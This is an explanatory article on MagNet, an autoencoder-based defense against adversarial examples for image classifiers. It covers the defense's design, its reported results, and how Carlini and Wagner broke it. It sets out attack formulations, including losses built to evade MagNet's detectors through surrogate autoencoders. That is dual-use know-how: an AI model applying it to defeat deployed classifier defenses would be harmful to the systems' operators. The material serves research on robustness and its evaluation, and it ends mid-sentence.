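# MagNet: an autoencoder defense against adversarial examples, and how it was broken

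## What problem does MagNet address, and how does it work?

MagNet is a defense designed to protect neural networks that classify images from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them but a person would not. Dongyu Meng of ShanghaiTech University and Hao Chen of the University of California, Davis, presented it in 2017 at CCS, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer security conference. MagNet processes each image before it reaches the classifier. Its detector rejects images that differ too much from normal ones. Its reformer replaces each remaining image with a cleaned-up copy, which the unchanged classifier then labels.

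### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they computed a barely visible change that made the network mislabel the image. Meng and Chen show a famous later case in *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, the slides of their conference talk. A classifier gives a photograph of a panda the label "panda" with probability 0.58. Adding a faint noise-like pattern to the photograph makes the classifier label it "gibbon" with probability 0.99.

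Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. In one experiment on handwritten digits, images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separate network with two layers of 100 units. Random noise more than four times as strong caused only a 5% error rate. An attacker can therefore target a secret model by building a similar one, making an adversarial image for it, and sending that image to the secret model.

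What counts as a slight alteration depends on how one measures it. The usual measures of distortion are norms of the change δ = x′ − x, where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and each pixel value runs from 0 to 1:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses three distance metrics. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. MagNet's detectors also use L1, which *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines as the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker changes four pixels of a greyscale image by 0.5 each, L0 is 4, L1 is 2, L2 is 1 and L∞ is 0.5. If the attacker instead changes all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by about 0.036 each, L2 is still 1, but L1 rises to 28 and L∞ falls to 0.036. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of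 these metrics matches human perception perfectly.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The strongest attack Meng and Chen knew of was the one from that same paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at Berkeley. It treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Write Zₜ for the logit of the true class and Zₒ for the highest logit among all the other classes. In the L2 version of the attack, with any wrong label counting as success, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes

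‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(Zₜ(x′) − Zₒ(x′), −κ)

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small. The second rewards progress toward a wrong label. If an image of a 7 has a logit of 12 for "7" and 9 for its nearest rival "1", then f is 3, and the attack adjusts pixels by gradient descent to bring that number down. Below zero, the rival has won.

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and the label does not flip, while a c that is too large causes more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search.

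The remaining parameter, κ (kappa), is the confidence of the attack. At κ = 0, the search gains nothing more once the wrong class is barely ahead. At κ = 20, it continues until the wrong class's logit leads by 20. This requires more distortion, but the example transfers better because the wrong class can lose some of its lead on a somewhat different model and still come out ahead.

### What the attacker knows

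This kind of attack needs gradients, so it matters which parts of a defended system the attacker can inspect. Three levels of attacker knowledge recur in the literature on MagNet, under conflicting names. The table lists each level with the terms used in *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of ten other detection schemes.

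| Attack | Knows the protected classifier | Knows the defense's design | Knows the defense's trained parameters | Term in Meng and Chen | Term in Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Yes | No | No | Blackbox | Zero-knowledge |
| Grey-box | Yes | Yes | No | Graybox | Limited-knowledge, also "black-box" |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whitebox | Perfect-knowledge |

The MagNet paper uses "blackbox" for an attacker who knows the structure, parameters and training procedure of the classifier MagNet protects, but doesn't know about the defense. In the tests, the adversarial examples came from attacks on the classifier without MagNet, so Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, call the setting oblivious. The term usually means something different. The taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025)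 defines a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge of the system, perhaps no more than the ability to send it queries. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, likewise define it as an attacker who can only observe a model's outputs. Compared with that attacker, MagNet's has the great advantage of full access to the classifier's gradients, but the handicap of not trying to evade the defense.

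A white-box attacker, who knows all the parameters, can treat MagNet and the classifier as one larger network and run the same optimization on it. Meng and Chen thought this very difficult to prevent and did not claim that MagNet would protect against it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that the strongest setting in which Meng and Chen claimed robustness was the grey-box one, where MagNet picks at random among several autoencoders and the attacker cannot know which it will pick.

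### A defense that leaves the classifier alone

Meng and Chen wanted a defense that did not modify the protected classifier, so that anyone could add it to an existing system. They also wanted it to train only on normal images, so that it would not depend on which attacks its designers knew. Each of the main defenses of the time lacked at least one of these properties.

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training set. It changes the classifier, and the defender has to decide which attacks to train on, a question Meng and Chen regarded as unanswered. The objection was fair, but NIST still lists adversarial training among the three classes of defense that have proved resilient. It requires a lot of computation and usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

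Defensive distillation works on the gradients instead. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, which makes the output probabilities less extreme. Those probabilities become the training labels for a second network of the same shape, also trained at temperature T. When the second network is put to use, the defender sets T back to 1. Its logits are far too large for that setting (with T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, against 5.8 without distillation), so the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and their gradients vanish. Older attacks failed as a result, but the Carlini-Wagner attack computes its gradients from the logits, which do not flatten out, and it succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried.

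Another approach left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from normal ones. How well such a detector works depends on the attacks used to train it. Meng and Chen report that, in an earlier design, a detector trained on faint perturbations flagged many normal images, while one trained on strong perturbations missed the faint ones. Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem when they trained two detectors of this type on their own attack. On small color photographs, catching 70% of the adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of the normal ones.

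### The manifold hypothesis

Recognizing an attack without having seen any requires a theory of what normal images have in common. MagNet uses the manifold hypothesis. A 28 × 28 greyscale image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the hypothesis, images of handwritten digits occupy a thin region of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Slanting a stroke or closing a loop would move an image along this manifold. Meng and Chen describe the hypothesis as speculation among researchers, and infer from it that adversarial examples lie off the manifold with high probability.

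MagNet defines an adversarial example as an input that the classifier and human judgment label differently and that does not occur naturally. Adversarial examples therefore lie outside the set of normal images by definition. The defense also assumes that a network trained on normal images can measure how far outside they lie, an empirical assumption that Carlini and Wagner soon cast doubt on.

Meng and Chen use the manifold to explain two ways a classifier can go wrong. An input may lie far from the manifold, like a picture with no digit in it, and the classifier must still assign one of its ten labels because it has no option to reject the input. Or an input may lie close to the manifold, in a region where the training data gave the classifier little guidance and it generalizes poorly. The detector is meant to handle the distant inputs and the reformer the near ones. The name MagNet refers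 to the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron filings but cannot move distant ones.

### One image through the system

Take an image x that reaches MagNet. It might be a clean 7, or a 7 that somebody has altered so that the classifier reads it as a 1. MagNet passes it to an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input at its output. An encoder turns the image into an internal representation and a decoder turns that back into an image, the copy ae(x). Training on N normal images minimizes the average squared difference between image and copy:

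(1/N) Σ ‖x − ae(x)‖₂²

(The MagNet paper calls this mean squared error but prints the norm without the square; Lu and colleagues restate it with the square.) An autoencoder that has seen only normal digits should copy normal digits well and other things badly. The size of the failure, the reconstruction error, is

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

and MagNet uses it as a stand-in for the distance between x and the data manifold. The choice of p matters somewhat. A larger p makes the error more sensitive to the worst single pixel, a smaller one spreads attention over all of them, and Meng and Chen found that one detector with L1 and one with L2 were enough to cover both ends.

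The detector rejects x if E(x) exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets without using adversarial examples. The defender runs a held-out set of clean validation images through the autoencoder, decides what share of them the system may reject by mistake, and sets the threshold to match. Meng and Chen write that they select the "highest" threshold that keeps false alarms below the chosen rate, but they must mean the lowest, since raising the threshold reduces false alarms and lets more attacks through. The version in Huawei's software library, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.mag_net*, sorts the errors on clean images and uses the permitted rate to decide how far down from the largest error to set the threshold. With 5,000 validation images and a permitted rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-largest error.

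An adversarial example with very little distortion may have a reconstruction error almost as low as a clean image's, and so fall below the threshold. For such cases MagNet has another kind of detector, which runs the protected classifier on both x and its reconstruction ae(x) and compares the two sets of probabilities. For a normal image, the outputs should agree because the reconstruction is nearly the same picture. Meng and Chen observed that for an adversarial example the outputs can differ a great deal even when the reconstruction error is small. The attacker has pushed the image just across a boundary between two classes, and the slight change from reconstruction may move it back.

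The measure of disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. (The slides of the talk show the related Kullback-Leibler divergence in its place.) With P for the classifier's probabilities on x, Q for those on ae(x), and M = ½(P + Q) for their average,

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/M(i))

It is 0 when P and Q are identical and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. MagNet again rejects an input when this value exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

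When one logit is far above the rest, softmax gives the top class a probability of nearly 1. If this happens for both the image and its copy, the divergence between their outputs is almost zero, even when their logits differ a lot. High-confidence attacks produce such logits, so MagNet divides all logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, as in distillation.

For example, if a two-class classifier gives logits of (10, 0) on the image and (6, 0) on its copy, the first class's probabilities at T = 1 are 0.99995 and 0.9975, and the divergence is about 0.0008. At T = 10, the logits become (1, 0) and (0.6, 0), the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.65, and the divergence rises to about 0.0043, more than five times as large. This does not guarantee better detection, because a higher temperature also changes the divergences of clean images, and the threshold moves with them. In Meng and Chen's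 tests, a low temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and a high one on high-confidence attacks, which is a reason to use both.

If any detector flags the image, MagNet rejects it and gives no label. Otherwise the image goes to the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reformer's copy instead of x. For a clean 7, the copy should be a nearly identical 7. For the altered 7, the autoencoder is meant to reproduce the digit without the perturbation, because it has learned to draw only normal digits. Meng and Chen also considered a cruder reformer that adds random noise to the input. They decided against it because noise moves both clean and adversarial images in arbitrary directions, while an autoencoder should barely change clean ones.

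### The networks themselves

Meng and Chen built MagNet for two standard image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and frogs.

On MNIST, MagNet used two reconstruction-error detectors, one with L1 and one with L2, and no divergence detector, which proved unnecessary. Each detector could reject at most 0.1% of the clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, MagNet used one reconstruction-error detector with L1, which could reject at most 0.5%, and two divergence detectors at temperatures of 10 and 40, which could reject at most 1% each. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the detectors together could reject up to 2.5% of clean validation images on CIFAR-10.

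The autoencoders are tiny. Every hidden layer is a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image, and has three filters of 3 × 3 pixels. The simpler of the two MNIST designs has two such layers and an output layer, for a total of 142 adjustable numbers, including one offset per filter. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder uses essentially the same design. This design never shrinks the image, so its structure doesn't force it to compress what it receives. In principle that is a weakness, because an autoencoder that copied every pixel would show no reconstruction error on any image, adversarial or not. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen countered this by adding a little random noise to the training images and training the network to remove it. The other MNIST design, which also serves as the reformer, halves the image's height and width in the middle and then enlarges it again.

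Meng and Chen tuned these networks only until they worked. Lu and colleagues later widened the hidden layers from three filters to 256 to get a more robust MagNet to attack, which increased the simpler MNIST autoencoder from 142 trainable parameters to about 595,000.

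## How well did MagNet do in its authors' tests?

In Meng and Chen's tests, MagNet handled nearly all adversarial examples on MNIST and most of those on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about the defense. In a grey-box test on CIFAR-10, where the attacker did not know which of eight autoencoders MagNet would use, it handled about 80%. When the attacker happened to target the autoencoder in use, MagNet handled almost none.

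### The scoring rule

Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an adversarial image if it either rejects the image or gives it the label a person would. On a clean image, only the right label counts as correct, so a rejection is an error. For example, if the detectors reject 900 of 1,000 adversarial images and the classifier correctly labels 60 of the other 100, accuracy under attack is 96%.

A rejection counts as a success on an adversarial image but as an error on a clean one, so a detector that rejected everything would score 100% on adversarial images and 0% on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 99.9% under one attack but only 86.8% on clean photographs, probably because its detectors rejected nearly all the attacked photographs. Those rejections counted as successes even if the classifier would have mislabeled the original photographs.

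Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter rule, under which a defense succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and also rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. Accuracy under attack then can't exceed clean accuracy, so MagNet could score at most 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers unaware of MagNet

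Meng and Chen ran ten attacks per dataset on the classifier alone, then tested MagNet on the resulting images. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label. They chose this goal over forcing a particular wrong label because it is easier to reach and its images transfer better, which makes the test harder for the defense.

Three of the methods were older than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The fast gradient sign method computes how the classifier's loss (a measure of its error on the true label l) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

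x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, l))

The iterative method takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps toward the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The table shows accuracy in percent, and ε is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST ε | Without MagNet | With MagNet | CIFAR-10 ε | Without MagNet | With MagNet |
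|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 0.010 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
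| DeepFool, L∞ | – | 19.1 | 99.4 | – | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | – | 0.0 | 99.5 | – | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | – | 0.0 | 99.8 | – | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | – | 0.0 | 92.0 | – | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| *No attack (clean images)* | – | 99.4 | 99.1 | – | 90.6 | 86.8 |

Six of the ten MNIST attacks were weak tests of MagNet, because the classifier alone still got 72% or more of the images right. The changes were tiny: an ε of 0.005 is a little more than one of the 255 steps from black to white per pixel. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, 30 times the larger L∞ limit in MagNet's tests. The useful evidence on MNIST comes from DeepFool and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 19.1% and 0% respectively.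 MagNet brought accuracy back above 99% on all of these except the L0 attack, which changes as few pixels as possible.

The CIFAR-10 attacks were a more serious test. Every attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 50%, and the L∞ limits were comparable to the 8/255 (about 0.031) that Madry and colleagues used. MagNet did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Meng and Chen attributed to the weaker CIFAR-10 classifier.

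MagNet did better against larger changes in the two L2 iterative tests on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 76.3% at a limit of 0.25 and 83.3% at 0.50, presumably because larger changes are easier to detect. But an attacker who may change an image by 0.50 may also change it by only 0.25, so MagNet's accuracy against that attacker is at most 76.3%.

A proof by Tramèr also gives reason to doubt that the highest CIFAR-10 scores would hold against every change of the same size. He showed that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2, although it would be too slow to use. When the detector rejects an image, this classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where the detector's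 labels are right.

If MagNet's 100% held for all changes of size 0.050, the construction would give a classifier with at least 86.8% accuracy at 0.025. According to Tramèr, the best classifiers of 2021 trained without extra data reached only about 79%, even at the smaller size of 0.016. It is much more likely that the fast gradient sign method missed changes that would have fooled MagNet.

On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy on MNIST by 0.3 percentage points, or three more errors per 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, an increase of two fifths, though Meng and Chen call this loss small too. Lu and colleagues, who trained their own MagNet, measured similar drops in accuracy, from 99.42% to 99.13% on MNIST and from 86.91% to 83.33% on CIFAR-10.

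### Raising the confidence of the attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most informative because an attacker can raise its confidence parameter, κ, to make adversarial examples transfer better, though this also distorts them more. Meng and Chen ran the L2 version with κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Without MagNet, the attack succeeded almost every time at every κ they tested.

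On CIFAR-10, most of the protection came from the reformer at low confidence and from the detectors at high confidence, where the distortion is larger. At intermediate confidence, the reformer was less effective and the detectors still missed too many adversarial examples, so accuracy dipped. Meng and Chen call this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, but note that accuracy stayed above 80%. An attacker who knew where the dip was could use that confidence every time, so the lowest accuracy is the figure that matters.

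On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99% at every confidence level. Meng and Chen had expected a dip there too, and thought the classifier and MagNet were strong enough to prevent it. Lu and colleagues, who could not reproduce the original defense results, found a dip between κ = 10 and κ = 20, where accuracy fell to about 90%.

The demo code that Meng and Chen released tests MagNet only against an oblivious L2 attack at various confidences, and it doesn't include the attack programs. It also lacked the CIFAR-10 defense and classifier, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them from the paper's description.

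Meng and Chen had not trained MagNet on any attack, so they conjectured that the results would carry over to other attacks. That may be true of other oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. But in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call resisting such attacks "an absolute bare-minimum" and say it is no sign that the defense will resist attackers who know about it.

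### Eight autoencoders and a random choice

To defend against attackers who do know about MagNet, Meng and Chen took an idea from cryptography. A good cipher is secure even if everyone knows how it works, because the key is secret, there are far too many keys to try, and no attack is better than trying them. In MagNet, the autoencoders would serve as the keys. The defender trains many of them and picks one at random for each session, each test set or even each image. If an adversarial example made for one autoencoder rarely fools another, the attacker has to find an image that fools them all.

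Carlini and colleagues say that a defense should not depend on hiding its design, but that the defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. A random choice made anew for each input is an acceptable secret, provided the attacker knows the options.

Autoencoders trained on the same images might turn out much alike, so Meng and Chen trained n of them together with a loss that penalizes resemblance:

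L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), (1/n) Σⱼ aeⱼ(x))

Here aeᵢ(x) is autoencoder i's copy of the image x, and MSE is the mean squared error between two images. The first sum is small when every copy is close to the original. The second sum is large when the copies differ from their average, so subtracting it rewards variety. Raising the constant α gives variety more weight, which makes the autoencoders more different but their copies worse.

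Suppose two autoencoders copy a single pixel with the value 0.5, and α is 0.2, the value Meng and Chen used. If both output 0.6, the first sum is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the second is 0, and the loss is 0.02. If one outputs 0.6 and the other 0.4, both sums are 0.02, and the loss falls to 0.016. Opposite errors therefore give a lower loss than shared ones. But two perfect copies would have a loss of 0, so at this setting, moving away from a perfect copy to make the outputs differ never lowers the loss. The second sum only affects how the autoencoders divide up the errors they make anyway.

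Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, labeled A to H, all with the same architecture and eight filters in each hidden layer. They trained the autoencoders separately for three passes through the data and then together for ten, using the loss above. The attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier with one autoencoder in front of it, and MagNet used one of the eight as its reformer.

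When MagNet used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, accuracy was 0.0%, or 0.1% for autoencoder G. When it used a different one, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When it chose one at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, depending on which one the attacker had targeted. The claim that diversity raises accuracy from 0 to 80% is based on these results.

The random-choice figures are simple averages. Images made to fool A gave these accuracies on the eight autoencoders:

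(0.0 + 92.1 + 93.2 + 92.8 + 93.3 + 92.8 + 92.5 + 92.3) / 8 = 81.1

The attack works the one time in eight that MagNet picks autoencoder A, and mostly fails when it picks any of the others. With 100 autoencoders, and the attack failing as often against those other than A, accuracy would be about 92%. If the images fooled the other autoencoders as well as they fooled A, accuracy would be near 0 no matter how many there were. So the result depends on adversarial examples not transferring from one autoencoder to another.

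Eight is also a very small number of keys. If MagNet chose a new key at random for each submission and the attacker could resubmit the same image, an image that fooled only A would have about a 66% chance (1 − (7/8)⁸) of getting through at least once in eight attempts.

Meng and Chen set up the attack in a way that made transfer unlikely. The Carlini-Wagner attack, as published, works on a single network, so they removed the detectors to let it run. Without detectors, they thought it unfair to test high-confidence images, which MagNet relies on the detectors to reject, so they set κ to 0. But adversarial examples transfer worst at κ = 0. Meng and Chen also built each image to fool just one autoencoder. They argued that diversity would force an attacker to fool all the autoencoders at once, but they did not measure how hard that is. Carlini and Wagner measured it soon afterwards.

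The attacker in this test had the exact parameters of one of the eight autoencoders, which is more than the paper's definition of a grey-box attack allows, since it gives the attacker no parameters. But in the slides of their talk, Meng and Chen describe a grey-box attacker who knows all the possible defenses and lacks only the choice made at run time. Such an attacker would have good reason to target all eight together.

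Choosing an autoencoder at random lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, from 90.6% for the classifier alone to 89.0%. That is higher than the full MagNet's 86.8%, but this version had no detectors, which can reject clean images by mistake.

### The authors' own caveats

Meng and Chen reported that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 100% of the time when they ran it directly on the reformer. They did not think a better autoencoder would solve this, because MagNet and the classifier together would have almost no adversarial examples only if they agreed with people on nearly every image off the data manifold. Meng and Chen saw no evidence that anyone could build such a system soon, and a slide in their talk is headed "Whitebox defense is not practical".

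They also left open how to find many autoencoders such that an attack on one rarely works on the others. They proposed their loss function as one method, with some experimental support, and suggested that future work try more autoencoders and different architectures.

Meng and Chen proposed comparing defenses on images changed at random within a set distance, because a defense may be tuned, even unintentionally, to the attacks used to test it. They acknowledged that a competent classifier would get most of these images right, so the comparison would need a great many of them. Even then, it would miss the rare changes that fool the classifier, which are what an attacker looks for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

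MagNet is based on two assumptions, that some function can measure how far an image is from the data manifold and that another can move the image closer without visibly changing it. Meng and Chen took MagNet's high accuracy as evidence that both were probably correct. Their most important caveat was that they could not rule out that the accuracy was high only because the best attacks of the time were too weak.

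## How was MagNet broken?

Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in November 2017, within weeks of its presentation at CCS. Meng and Chen had already conceded that MagNet was vulnerable in the white-box setting, and Carlini and Wagner showed that it also failed in the grey-box setting, where it was claimed to be secure. Their attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images, with changes only moderately larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. In 2018, Lu and colleagues found that even attacks made without any knowledge of MagNet usually succeeded against it.

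### Attacking copies of the defense

A grey-box attacker lacks the defender's autoencoders but can train similar ones. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 to use as both detectors and reformers, separate from the defender's 16. They then searched for images that fooled all 32 at once, expecting these images to fool the defender's autoencoders as well.

Write Rⱼ for the attacker's j-th reformer, Dⱼ(x′) for the score its j-th detector gives an image x′, and τⱼ for that detector's threshold. To make MagNet label x′ as a chosen wrong class t, the attacker minimizes

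‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

where the classifier loss and the detector loss are

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max(max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ)

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small, as in the original Carlini-Wagner attack. The classifier loss sums, over all the reformers, how far the logit of class t falls below the largest other logit after the reformer has processed the image. The detector loss sums how far the image's score exceeds each detector's threshold. For example, if three detectors with a threshold of 1 give an image scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the detector loss is 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. It reaches zero when the image passes every detector. Carlini and Wagner chose c and d together by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

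The attacker's autoencoders differ slightly from the defender's, so an image that barely fools the attacker's may not fool the defender's. Carlini and Wagner allowed for this with two safety margins. They set κ to 1, which required the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1. They also set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean validation images, while the defender's rejected only 0.1%. With 5,000 validation images, the attacker's threshold is about the 50th-largest reconstruction error, while the defender's is about the fifth-largest. An image that passes the stricter detectors usually passes the defender's by a comfortable margin.

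Meng and Chen used the 0.1% rate on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.5% or 1% per detector. Carlini and Wagner don't mention this difference. If their CIFAR-10 defender also used 0.1%, its detectors were easier to evade than the original ones.

| Dataset | Success without MagNet | Mean L2 distortion | Success with MagNet | Mean L2 distortion | Increase in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
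| MNIST | 100% | 1.64 | 99% | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.45 | 50% |

The distortions are averages over the first 1,000 test images, each with a wrong class picked at random as the target. Hitting a chosen class is harder than producing any wrong label, which was the goal in Meng and Chen's tests. The changes were still small. A distortion of 0.45, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two of its 255 steps. On MNIST, a distortion of 2.25 shifts each pixel by about 20 steps, which is easier to see. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected that tuning them would reduce the distortion further.

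Their conclusion gives the increase in distortion as about 30%, which is less than either figure for MagNet. That number is a rough summary of the results for three defenses they broke in the same paper, each on two datasets. The six increases range from 6% to 67% and average about 35%.

Meng and Chen trained their eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another. Carlini and Wagner don't report whether they used this penalty. If they didn't, a more varied collection might have resisted their attack somewhat better.

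### Why the attack worked

An autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. Three years before MagNet, Gu and Rigazio had noted in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) that an attacker can always pass the error signal back through any pre-processing step and find new adversarial examples.

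Gu and Rigazio had tested a defense much like MagNet's reformer. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and put it in front of four classifiers. It corrected at least 90% of the errors, even when it had trained on adversarial images made for a different classifier. They also trained an autoencoder without adversarial images, by teaching it to remove random noise added to normal images. At the lower of two noise levels, this reduced the error rate on adversarial images from nearly 100% to between 5% and 12%.

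They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network. The attack succeeded with less distortion than the classifier alone had required:

| Classifier | Average distortion, classifier alone | Average distortion, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 0.098 | 0.043 |
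| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 |

So the autoencoder made these classifiers easier to fool once the attacker took it into account. Gu and Rigazio suggested that it had more blind spots of its own because it was trained without regard to classification. The noise-trained version had the same weakness. MagNet did raise the distortion an attacker needed, but Carlini and Wagner's images also had to get past its detectors and transfer to unseen autoencoders, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the reformer.

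The attacker used gradients to find images that fooled the 32 local autoencoders. These images also fooled the defender's, probably because all of these networks had learned nearly the same function. They had similar designs and were all trained to copy normal images as closely as possible. An image that fools 32 autoencoders has to exploit something they share rather than a quirk of one network, and another autoencoder trained in the same way will probably share it too. MagNet compares the defender's random choice of autoencoder to a cryptographic key, but the attacker didn't have to guess the key because one image worked for almost all keys.

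### Small reconstruction errors on abnormal images

The detector assumes that an autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs abnormal ones poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely. Their simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs each input by projecting it onto the flat surface that best fits the training data. Any point on that surface projects to itself, so its reconstruction error is zero, however far it lies from the training data.

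Suppose the normal data are points on the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A linear autoencoder trained on these points reconstructs (50, 50) perfectly, even though it is far from all of them. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.7), which is close to the normal data, as (0.6, 0.6), an error of 0.14. A detector based on reconstruction error would accept the distant point and might reject the near one.

MagNet's autoencoders are non-linear, and pixel values can't exceed 1. But Bouman and Heskes found the same kind of failure in experiments with non-linear autoencoders, including on images, even when a narrow middle layer forced the network to compress its input. MagNet's simpler autoencoders have no such layer. The detector loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack exploits this weakness by steering the search toward changes that the autoencoders copy well.

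The reformer can fail in a similar way. Carlini and Wagner measured this on APE-GAN, not MagNet. APE-GAN also cleans images before classification, using a network from a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce images that a second can't distinguish from real ones. Cleaning moved the attacked images further from the originals, from a mean distance of 4.3 to 5.8, and darkened faint lines that the attack had added. (These distances seem to be on a different scale from the L2 figures above, so only the comparison between them matters.)

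### Are adversarial examples off the manifold?

Even a perfect measure of distance to the data manifold would help only if adversarial examples lie off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each data point was a list of 500 numbers and lay on one of two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network had to tell which sphere a point was on.

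After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran an attack that pulled the point back onto its sphere after every step, so that it never left the manifold. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A perfect version of MagNet's detector would have accepted all of these errors, because they were ordinary data points.

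They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this dataset. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

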